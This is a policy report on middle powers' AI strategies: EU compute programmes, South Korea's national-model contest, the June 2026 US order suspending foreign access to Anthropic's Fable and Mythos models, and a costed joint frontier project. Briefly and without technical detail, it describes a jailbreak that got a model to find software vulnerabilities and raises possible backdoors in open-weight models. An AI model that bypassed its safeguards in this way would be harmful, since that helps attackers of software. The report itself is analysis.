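Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, is Europe's closest equivalent to a frontier laboratory. It is private and has released many of its models with open weights. Its best model was 6 to 12 months behind the American and Chinese leaders in late 2025, and it charged $2 to $5 per million tokens while DeepSeek charged $0.50 to $2. At its mid-2025 rate, OpenAI earned Mistral's projected annual revenue in a little over two days. Negele and colleagues therefore question whether European companies can keep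 paying for new models. Still, Mistral signed the whole code of practice, which the far larger Meta refused to sign, so it evidently thought it could afford to comply.

The EU is trying to provide the compute that its companies lack. Its AI factories give researchers and start-ups access to public supercomputers. The planned gigafactories would be much larger, with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027 or 2028. Five of them would have about 500,000 chips, while OpenAI alone expected to have well over a million by the end of 2025. The gigafactories are part of InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion. Only about €7 billion of that was new public money as of November 2025, so the programme depends mostly on private investors, even though it is supposed to make up for their caution.

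The Commission also plans competitions to develop open frontier models, with free use of public supercomputers for the winners. This is closer to state-led development than anything in the AI Act, but the Commission had not published a budget for it by November 2025.

In June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to address the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign cloud companies, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The Commission aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, partly by setting up zones where data centres are easier to build. American capacity may itself triple between 2023 and 2027, so Europe could meet its target and still not catch up. The EU hopes to adopt the law in late 2027, according to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework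 Creates New Compliance Tiers*.

The proposal also defines four levels of sovereignty for cloud services. The lowest requires companies to store and process data within the EU. The highest allows no foreign interference, but the Commission expects only 1 percent of public services to need it. Techzine reports that when public bodies score providers, only 15 of 120 points are meant purely to favour European companies. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) concludes that the plan is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build a European alternative. Stricter sovereignty rules would do little for Mistral's models unless they also brought European developers more customers or cheaper compute.

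### Is Europe ready for AGI?

Negele and colleagues conclude that it is not. They reviewed about 300 sources to judge how well European governments understand frontier AI, what resources and bargaining power Europe has, and whether its strategies fit together. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, which is slightly narrower than requiring it to do so at nearly all cognitive work. They think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. RAND Europe first published their report in December 2025, and they reissued it in May 2026 without new evidence.

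Britain's AI Security Institute started its work on understanding AI with more than twice the €46 million budget of the EU's AI Office, and it can hire more flexibly. The AI Office also has no mandate for national security, and Germany has no AI safety institute.

Europe's strongest source of bargaining power is ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. But ASML relies on American technology, and national governments hold most of the authority over export controls. If Europe used ASML to pressure the United States, it would be threatening the country that supplies much of its defence and cloud computing. Access to the EU's roughly 440 million consumers also gives it some bargaining power, as long as American companies think serving them is worthwhile.

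EU decision-making is a further weakness. A qualified majority of member states can pass AI regulation, but tax and budget measures to build compute may need unanimity, which would let one state block them. Hungary once used its veto to delay €18 billion in aid to Ukraine. The EU can therefore regulate AI more easily than it can fund it, which may be one reason its AI law is more advanced than its laboratories.

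The report is more convincing on particular weaknesses than on its main recommendation, which is that the Commission's president should order another report. The new report would be modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, but a year later the EU had fully implemented only 43 of Draghi's 383 recommendations. The report's answer is that Europe may get only a few chances to spend hundreds of billions of euros and should first work out how. Some of its evidence is also out of date. The scientific panel did not exist when it was written, and Uuk reports that officials from the member states heard a presentation on a Transformative AI Strategy for Europe in November 2026.

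### Which rules the EU postponed

In 2026 the EU changed the AI Act's timetable through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. The main delay was to the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
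| High-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

Competition was probably not the only reason for the delay. The Commission's original proposal made the delay depend on whether technical standards were ready, and companies can't easily comply with a rule before the standard for meeting it is finished. The new ban also shows that the EU was still willing to add rules.

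The EU has so far kept its rules for frontier models on schedule despite American pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. Formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would test the EU's resolve more than the Omnibus did. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, sees a clear danger that competition will lead companies to release products they have not tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Commission can keep such products off the European market, but even winning cases against the companies would not allow it to slow that competition.

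The EU postponed the rules that would have imposed costs on many European companies, including banks, manufacturers and employers, but kept the rules that mostly affect foreign laboratories on schedule. Governments find it much easier to be strict with an industry that employs few of their own voters. In late 2023, while Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were trying to catch up, France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving the most general models to self-regulation. If the gigafactories help a European company reach the frontier, its home government will have more reason to ask the EU to delay the rules it kept on schedule.

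## South Korea: a state-run contest for a national model

Since June 2025, South Korea's government has run a contest to develop a national AI model. It supplies several companies with chips and data, compares their models about every six months and eliminates the weakest. By December 2026 three teams remained, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage, and the government planned to choose two finalists in February 2027. The judges had eliminated one entrant that built the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China, though that model was well behind the world's leading models.

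### How the contest works

The Ministry of Science and ICT cut 15 applicants to ten and then, on 4 August 2025, to five. The five were Naver Cloud, NC AI and the three survivors. They were to share 200 billion won (roughly $150 million) in support, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). Chips were so scarce that SK Telecom and Naver Cloud leased theirs for the other three teams to use, according to Particle.news' *South Korea Selects Five Consortia for Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project*.

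The support has grown since then. Each team had 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026, and the ministry planned about 1,000 each for the second half. Renting 1,000 for six months costs about 40 billion won ($30 million).

Each model was supposed to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the best foreign models released in the previous six months. The target therefore rises whenever an American or Chinese laboratory releases a better model.

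Teams also have to train their models from scratch. The ministry's definition says a team must design the architecture, build the data and train the model from newly initialised weights, which are normally random numbers. It may not fine-tune a foreign model. The definition, quoted in ZDNet Korea's *LG AI연구원·SK텔레콤·업스테이지, 'K-AI' 1차 평가 통과* (2026), doesn't mention distillation, so a model trained from random weights might still learn a good deal from a foreign model's answers.

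### Two rounds of results

LG won the first round in January 2026, scoring 33.6 out of 40 on benchmarks, 31.6 out of 35 from experts and 25 out of 25 from users. NC AI scored too low to advance. Naver Cloud finished in the top four, but the ministry disqualified it under the from-scratch rule because it had reused a vision encoder, the component that converts images into numbers, from Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba could not have withdrawn an encoder that Naver already had on its own servers, so the rule did more to ensure that Korean engineers could build every part than to protect the country's supply of parts.

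The ministry had lost two teams instead of one, so it held another selection. Motif Technologies, a start-up it had rejected in 2025, won the extra place.

In the second round, in August 2026, benchmarks again counted for 40 marks. Of these, 25 depended on an index from the company Artificial Analysis that combines nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and office tasks. Ten experts awarded 35 marks, and the last 25 came from 49 professional users and 185 members of the public.

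| Team | Model | Artificial Analysis index | Final score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | 65.8 (eliminated) |

The index scores are from iNews24's *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (2026). 서울신문's *공정성 논란 휩싸인 독파모* (2026) reports that the ministry released the final scores after Motif objected to the result. Motif argued that converting index scores into marks had hidden the gap between the models.

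Motif has a case for disputing its elimination. The published figures fit a simple conversion in which the ministry divided each index score by four, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth only 4 marks. If the ministry had instead given the best model all 25 marks and scaled the others in proportion, Motif would have finished with about 79.1 and LG with about 77.7, and LG would have been eliminated. Both methods are defensible, so the result may have depended on which one the ministry chose.

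Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister, said Motif had done worse on usability. Usability is reasonable to test, since developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks without making it more useful. But 15 of the experts' 35 marks were for plans to spread the model through industry, which is easier for a telecoms company with millions of customers. Motif also asked whether the users had known whose model they were testing, because users who knew might have favoured familiar brands. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said he would consider changing the evaluation, which officials had designed a year and a half earlier.

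LG fell from first to third in seven months. Within about a year, officials rejected Motif, admitted it and then eliminated it. If rankings change this quickly, a test every six months is a poor way to decide which companies deserve support for years.

### A second programme

The gap between the best Korean model and the leading model narrowed in 2026. According to 이, in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*, the best Korean model scored 32 on the index in January, compared with 51 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and in August Motif 3 scored 47, compared with 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. If the two editions of the index are comparable, the best Korean score rose from 63 to 75 percent of the leader's. But Motif 3 still scored below GPT-5.2's January result, and the best team left after Motif's elimination scored 59 percent of the leader's score.

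LG has improved since then. Its K-EXAONE 2.5, released in November, scored 74.6 on the office automation test AutomationBench, up from 16.9 for the previous version. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 74.9, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). However, LG ran the tests itself. Flash is also DeepSeek's lightweight model, according to 이's *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (2026). LG also cut the number of supported languages from ten to two.

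By October the government had accepted that the contest would not reach the frontier. It planned a separate programme, starting in 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment that companies would have to match. According to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026), about 3.9 trillion won of the public money is expected to pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data. The state would take shares in return for its investment. On 2 December the National Assembly passed a science budget with 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and skilled people, which presumably includes much of the programme's public funding.

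Ryu says that companies and experts agreed on the need to concentrate resources instead of dividing them among competitors. But merging the three remaining teams would have given the combined team only about 3,000 chips, so most of the planned increase comes from spending more. The government could also give several teams 3,000 chips each, which would keep the independent attempts that Japan's Fifth Generation project lacked.

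Ryu says it is unrealistic, even with the extra money, to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. He told reporters that the aim is a model close to China's best open ones (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

### The POSCO argument

*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay on whether middle powers should build their own models, uses the history of the South Korean steelmaker POSCO to challenge standard economic advice. Economists would normally advise a country to follow its comparative advantage by specialising in whatever it produces most cheaply relative to other goods.

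In 1969 the World Bank concluded that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel and should make machinery instead. The country had no iron ore, little capital and a small home market, and nearby Japan had Nippon Steel, the world's most efficient producer. After the Bank's assessment, the US Export-Import Bank declined to lend to the Korean steelmaker POSCO. President Park Chung-hee went ahead anyway. By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. In 1985 POSCO's production costs were lower than Nippon Steel's and two-thirds lower than US Steel's. A year later it agreed to help modernise one of US Steel's plants in California. In 1991 the World Bank acknowledged that it had not expected South Korea to change its comparative advantage.

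The essay, written by someone who helped the British government decide against building a national model, concludes that countries should use American frontier models while they can but maintain their own in case they lose access. It also advises against relying on open-weight models, because American companies don't release the weights of their best models and Chinese open-weight models might contain backdoors.

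POSCO is one success, memorable because it was so unlikely. Nigeria began building its Ajaokuta steelworks around 1980, also with state money and great ambitions, but the plant has never worked as a complete mill. The World Bank's advice may have been good on average even though it was wrong about South Korea.

### What carries over from steel

State capital is the part of South Korea's earlier industrial policy that transfers best to AI. A steel mill and a frontier model both require a large investment before they earn anything, and a government can wait longer than most private investors. But the gap between South Korea's spending and its competitors' is wider now. Even if companies match the planned $3.5 billion, the total would be about 1 percent of what America's four largest cloud companies planned to spend in 2026.

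Engineers also learn by doing in both steelmaking and AI. POSCO's workers improved with each furnace they ran, and a team that has trained one large model wastes less compute on the next. However, Japan helped POSCO with money and technology, while OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason to keep their training methods secret. Published Chinese research does give Korean teams some technical help.

Imports are a bigger problem for AI. South Korea could buy ore and coal from several countries, but nearly all its AI teams' chips come from Nvidia, and the US government can restrict their sale. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist argued in 2025 that chip makers like Nvidia would gain most from national AI projects. The frontier programme's budget supports this argument, with over 80 percent set aside for Nvidia's chips. South Korea does have some bargaining power, because Samsung and SK Hynix make much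 of the memory that Nvidia's chips need. Upstage has also worked with FuriosaAI, a Korean AI chip designer.

The comparison fails because steel furnaces stay useful for much longer than AI models. POSCO began making steel in 1973 and took about twelve years to beat Nippon Steel on cost, and its early furnaces were still useful then. K-EXAONE 2.0 was out of date within months. A country that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep paying for new models. Only the skills, data and chips carry over, and the chips also age quickly.

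POSCO could win customers by charging less than foreign steelmakers, but a Korean laboratory cannot undercut a Chinese model that anyone can download for free. It has to offer something else, such as better Korean or the assurance that a ministry can use its model for sensitive work. K-EXAONE 2.0 didn't clearly offer better Korean, since it scored below Chinese models on a test of professional knowledge in the language.

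The Bloomberg columnist would rather governments paid for applications in fields like health care and finance, built on whatever model is available. This is close to Ding's argument that countries gain most by spreading a technology. The columnist's advice is good as long as foreign models remain available and safe to use, but the essay expresses doubt that they will.

### Safety rules and the contest

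South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it covers both uses and models. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI and label its output. If they use AI for decisions that greatly affect people's lives, such as hiring or lending, they must manage the risks and keep a person in charge. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. The penalties are far lighter than the EU's, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $22,000), and the ministry said it would not impose any fines for at least the first year.

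The developers of the largest models also have to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report to the ministry. The threshold is 10²⁶ floating-point operations of training, ten times higher than in the EU. The chips that the state supplied in the first half of 2026 could not have taken a team that far:

*training compute ≈ chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds*

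A B200 chip performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If 768 of them ran for six months at 40 percent of capacity, they would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a ninth of the threshold. The contest's models were therefore exempt from the Act's main safety duties unless a team added a great many chips of its own. The frontier programme's 10,000 newer chips could pass the threshold within six months.

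The contest did little to fill this gap. 세계일보's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…최종 2팀 2027년 초 선정* lists the marks for the second round, and none were specifically for safety. The experts praised LG for managing its model's risks, so safety could affect a team's score, but the ministry published no safety test that every entrant had to pass. In October 2026, South Korea's AI Safety Institute was still building a national system for evaluating models.

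The ministry's control of chips gave it much more leverage over the teams than the Act did. A team dropped from the contest would lose chips worth 40 billion won every six months, over 1,300 times the Act's maximum fine. The ministry could have required each model to pass tests of whether it helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons before giving the team its next chips, but it did not. The omission probably did little harm in 2026, because anyone could already download Chinese models that were about as capable. The omission would matter more if the frontier programme succeeded.

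### What the contest can achieve

The contest is very unlikely to produce a frontier model. A realistic aim is a reliable second-tier model that nobody abroad can switch off, but Korean companies also have to want to use it. Bae concedes that many workplaces use Chinese open-weight models, as iNews24 reports, and says the next goal is AI that people choose in practice.

The government is trying to create some of that demand. Free public AI services from SK Telecom, KT and Kakao were due to start on 15 December 2026, and at least half of what they offer must run on domestic models, according to Báo Mới's *Dự án 'AI toàn dân'*. POSCO's customers, such as shipyards and car makers, needed steel anyway, whereas some users of these services will get a Korean model because the state required it. It is not yet clear whether people will keep using the services when ChatGPT also has a free version.

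The argument that the contest builds domestic skill is stronger. Ryu says that few Korean companies were trying to build their own models before the contest. After its elimination, Motif said it could not have built Motif 3 without the government giving a small start-up a chance (서울신문's *한국 대표 독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 3파전…모티프 탈락* (2026)). Motif had reason to speak well of the ministry, which was about to distribute 4.7 trillion won, but a small company would have struggled to pay 40 billion won for six months of computing. If skill is the contest's main benefit, eliminating teams is wasteful, because each round takes chips away from engineers who have just learned how to use them.

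## The June 2026 order cutting foreign access to American models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, Americans included, and the government lifted the order 18 days later. The order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

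### From release to withdrawal

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, had extra protections against misuse, especially for cyberattacks. Mythos lacked some of these protections and went only to selected organisations. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get Mythos (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Anthropic published the system card for the new versions on 9 June and released them that week.

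The directive arrived on Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon had found it.

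Anthropic said the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no laboratory could release a new model.

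Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

### What the government ordered

Accounts of the order's scope differ. The Philippine Inquirer's headline was *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos* (2026), but CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) says the directive applied only to foreign nationals and did not require a general shutdown. The narrower account has better support because both Anthropic and a US official confirmed it.

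Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it had no quick way to tell who was foreign. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, so blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough. An email address and a payment card don't reveal a customer's nationality. Many people also use a model through another company's software, and Greenberg Traurig points out that the restriction could extend to those indirect uses.

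In *The Moonshot*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht (2026) thinks the administration wanted a shutdown for domestic cybersecurity reasons and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool it could use quickly. He is inferring officials' motives, but his account would explain why they made no exception for allies.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. OpenAI described the restriction as a government request. Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, calls it a directive, and Winter-Levy writes that the government barred a public release. The president's order earlier that month had described government vetting as voluntary, so "request" is probably the right legal term. Still, OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its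 two best products. It sent officials a list of customers and received feedback, but nobody outside knew the criteria, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*.

Gokkoyun (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that in late June the Commerce Department let "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. The government later dropped the limits on GPT-5.6 too.

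### Depending on another country's security decisions

The directive took effect late on a Friday night, Frankfurt time. A bank there that had built software on Fable could not have appealed to any German or European authority. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to bar a dangerous model from the European market, but gives it no power to require that a useful model stay available.

The order did little direct damage. The bank could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that stayed available, and it would have had Fable back within three weeks. American customers lost access too. The greater harm probably comes afterwards, because companies will hesitate to reorganise their work around a model that could disappear overnight. The risk of another order can slow adoption abroad even if Washington never issues one. If Ding is right that countries gain most by spreading a technology,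 slower adoption is a serious loss.

The interruption was worse for cyber defence. Anthropic had first offered Mythos to organisations that protect critical software, because the model finds flaws quickly. Institutions in the fifteen partner countries lost access almost as soon as they were due to get it, and when the government relaxed the order, American organisations got access first.

An order like this can also make other countries safer. If Fable had been easy to turn into a hacking tool, withdrawing it would have protected Brazilian hospitals as well as American ones, and faster than Brazil's government could have acted. But the officials deciding on the order were weighing risks to the United States. Leicht calls the allies "collateral damage" and says nobody seriously considered the effects on them.

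### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

The United States also sets conditions on hardware. In May 2025 it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on plans for a 5-gigawatt campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi, which American companies would operate. The Emirates promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones and to keep American chips from reaching other countries. They also promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as their own. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, had already agreed to remove Huawei's equipment as part of a deal for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft.

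In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. Each chip would use roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so 35,000 would use about 70 megawatts, less than 2 percent of the campus's planned power. Filling the campus would take many more licences of that size, and Washington could change its terms each time.

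The Emirates at least knew these conditions in advance, and the chips they have already installed will keep working if relations deteriorate. But hosting the chips would not have protected them from the June order, because an Emirati engineer using Fable on a server in Abu Dhabi was still a foreign national. Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) explains that whoever has legal authority over the company that owns a model controls the model, wherever it runs.

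The article presents Gulf money as a possible way around this, and notes that the region's sovereign wealth funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. That money could pay for a laboratory outside American jurisdiction, but the laboratory would still need American licences to get the best chips.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and his two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published their advice to middle powers in October 2026. They argue that the right strategy depends on two things nobody can yet predict: how fast frontier AI improves, and the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives.

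Combining the speed of progress with the size of the gap between the best models and cheap ones gives four scenarios. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. Judging by their names, Tiered Access probably has a large gap and slower progress, while cheap models stay close to the best in both Transform or Die, where progress is fast, and Adopt for Advantage, where it is slow. The two variables are linked, as the authors acknowledge, because progress that depends on enormous amounts of compute would tend to be fast and to widen the gap.

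Chokepoint World is the most dangerous scenario for middle powers. In it, one or a few companies build systems that others can't copy, partly because those companies have learned to block distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The US government then has the means and the motive to restrict access to the best models. The paper describes the June order as an early sign of this.

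ASML's monopoly on EUV machines gives the Netherlands the clearest chokepoint of its own. If the gap is large, it can offer cooperation on chip-making equipment in return for guaranteed access to models. Forethought, a research group, suggests a broader bargain in which allies help the United States compete with China in exchange for continued access, but admits that it is hard to ensure allies get that access. A Dutch threat to withhold new machines would also work slowly, reducing the supply of chips over several years, whereas the United States can cut off access to a model in an evening. If the gap is small, the Netherlands has less need to bargain, because its companies can use cheap models.

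Brazil has over 200 million people but makes nothing irreplaceable in the chip supply chain. It has some of the world's largest rare earth deposits but mines very little of them. In Chokepoint World it would probably be among the last to get the best models, and would have to bargain with access to its market and electricity. If the gap is small, it could do nearly as well as the Netherlands by training engineers to put cheap models to use. Brazil should therefore spend mostly on adoption, and treat a chokepoint in rare earths as a slow and uncertain investment.

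The Carnegie paper recommends finding a chokepoint in almost every scenario. The June order casts doubt on this advice, since Dutch users lost Fable along with Brazilian ones. Leverage works only if the other government considers what it might lose, and according to Leicht, American officials did not think about the allies at all. Leverage may work better against a deliberate, lasting restriction, when there is time to negotiate.

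A country can also face two of these scenarios at once. ORF Middle East (2026) claims that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work at a fraction of the price. If so, the gap between Chinese and American models is small for an insurance company drafting letters. But the gap in finding software flaws was evidently large enough in June to alarm the American government.

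### Specialising, aligning, sharing and hedging

In February 2026, the London think tank Chatham House published *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, which describes four ways for a middle power to gain more control over AI. The table adds an example of each and how it would probably fare if Washington cut off access again.

| Option | Example | If Washington cut off access again |
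|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, in chip-making machines | It could bargain, given time |
| Align with the United States or China | The Emirates, with the United States | It would lose access with everyone else |
| Share sovereignty with other countries | The EU's public supercomputers | It could keep running models that members had built |
| Hedge among suppliers from several countries | Japan, with American technology and its own Japanese-language models | It could switch to weaker models |

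Sharing could go as far as jointly building a frontier model. Chatham House bases its options on a country's strengths and alliances, while Carnegie starts from how the technology develops. Together, they reveal a problem with aligning with the United States. Privileged access to American models is most valuable when those models are far ahead of others, which is also when Washington has the most reason to restrict them.

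### The case for importing AI

In *Import Imperatives*, written four months before the order, Leicht recommends something close to hedging. He argues that middle powers need the best AI because small differences can decide a competition, as they do in financial trading, where firms pay heavily to be microseconds faster. AI-written legal challenges might overwhelm a ministry with inferior AI, and a ministry defending a power grid might face attackers with better models. But he thinks middle powers are very unlikely to build frontier models themselves, because they lack the capital, chips and energy.

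Leicht worries most about national models that do moderately well, because they fail slowly and ministers can meanwhile cite them as proof that the government is dealing with the problem. Governments are also tempted to create demand for these models by making officials and companies use them in place of better products. He would give domestic developers limited support without shielding them from imports, and negotiate national agreements with several foreign suppliers.

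He separates three risks that such agreements have to cover. A supplier may raise its prices, so a country needs software that lets it switch models easily. Suppliers may also run short of compute and reserve what they have for their own customers or training runs, so he recommends contracts with data centres in several places. An exporter may also cut off access. To prepare for this, a government needs secure computers for its most sensitive work and a weaker fallback model, such as Mistral's, which European allies could maintain together.

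Leicht treated a complete cutoff as a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporter's credibility for a long time. The June order was a brief version of it, apparently issued without much thought. Having several suppliers would have helped less than he expected, because Washington restricted the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks, and contracts with five American companies still depend on one government. The fallback model therefore deserves a larger share of the budget than a plan built mainly on imports would give it.

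After the order, Leicht still thought access agreements were the best approach, but no longer in every scenario. He writes that if the best models determine economic and military power, and American policy stays this volatile, any reasonable country would conclude that it needs its own frontier model, whatever the cost.

The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects a later proposal by Leicht because tying European industry to American laboratories would make Europe even more dependent on them. Her worry is reasonable, since the United States has used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. But avoiding American models has little downside only while the alternatives are nearly as good.

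Downloading an open-weight model in advance is the cheapest way for a country to protect itself against losing access, though a Chinese model would need checking for backdoors. ORF Middle East advises governments to plan from the start how they would leave a supplier. A hospital that had tested its software on a second model before June could have kept using it through the 18 days, with somewhat worse results.

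## The proposal for a joint frontier project by middle powers

Middle powers could also stop depending on American models by building a frontier model together. In June 2026, days after the order that cut off foreign access to Fable, Leicht estimated that an alliance of democracies could build one for about $500 billion over four years. He doubts it will happen, and says readers may take his plan either as a proposal or as proof that the idea is hopeless. In November 2025, a group of researchers had published a much cheaper plan that relied mostly on computers Europe was already planning to build.

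### Where the $500 billion would go

| Item | Cost (billion dollars) | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, using 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political support | 80 | Electricity subsidies, payments to regions that host data centres and to people who lose out |
| Staff | 65 | Just over 3,000 people |
| Rented compute | 25 | Computers to use until the new ones are ready |
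| Buying existing companies | 25 | About half of the members' AI sector, including teams from firms like Mistral |
| Energy | 13 | Electricity, power plants and grid improvements |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | American coding agents for the first 18 months |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht says he is no expert on chips or data centres and claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

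The total cost depends most on the number of chips. At his prices, each installed chip costs about $96,000, so every million chips adds almost $100 billion. If the project needed only 500,000 chips, the number planned for the EU's five gigafactories, the total would fall to about $260 billion. If it needed six million, the total would be nearly $800 billion. Doubling everyone's pay would add only $65 billion.

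Leicht arrived at three million by assuming the project needs about as much compute as one leading American laboratory has scheduled. The final training run would use only a small part of this compute, and the rest would go to experiments, further training and running the project's own coding agents. He doesn't estimate these uses separately, so the most important number in the budget depends on what rivals are building.

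Some of the smaller items are also rough guesses. The proposal budgets $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff, or about $3.3 million per person per year, because the project would have to pay in cash what American laboratories pay partly in shares. Another $10 billion would compensate recruits for shares they gave up by leaving their old employers. The $3 billion for electricity looks too low, since at $60 per megawatt-hour it would run 5.5 gigawatts of data centres for only about a year, but tripling it would add just $6 billion.

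In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Leicht said that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the project's cost. Fewer chips would be left to buy, the American laboratories would be further ahead and less willing to sell their agents, and the US government would be more alert to the project. At that rate, a project approved in December 2026 would cost about $600 billion. Leicht gave no breakdown, and added that by the time governments had agreed to $600 billion, the price might be $1 trillion. The rate is therefore very uncertain, but if he is right that the cost is rising, a coalition that negotiates slowly may never approve a large enough budget.

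### Who would join and who would run it

Leicht would ideally include the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea, and perhaps Taiwan. He expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to stay out at first because they still hope to do better through their own relations with Washington. That leaves the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely founders. $125 billion a year would be roughly half a percent of their combined GDP. They could afford it, but the EU's InvestAI programme had only about €7 billion of new public money in total.

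The project would be a company organised like an American laboratory, with a small group of well-known researchers in charge. Each government would appoint a "czar", a senior official with a technical team, to speak for it. The governments would own the company and could sell shares later, but a government that left early would lose its stake. Leicht thinks the company could produce its first model, a few months behind the frontier, soon after its first data centres opened, and that if things went well it could produce a frontier model within two years of the company's launch.

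He rejects a cheaper project that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if Washington restricts the best models, a follower can't distil them or even see what they can do, and being second offers little protection. If it doesn't, importing them is cheaper and gives better results. But he doesn't account for short interruptions. The June order lasted 18 days, and a domestic model four months behind would have been an adequate substitute for most customers.

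Leicht himself would still rather bargain for access. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, February 2026) argued that middle powers should compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht now favours offering American laboratories new data centres in return for the same access American customers get. He would switch to the joint project if Washington blocked such deals or stopped sending chips to allied data centres, provided governments really wanted to build.

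### The Oxford blueprint

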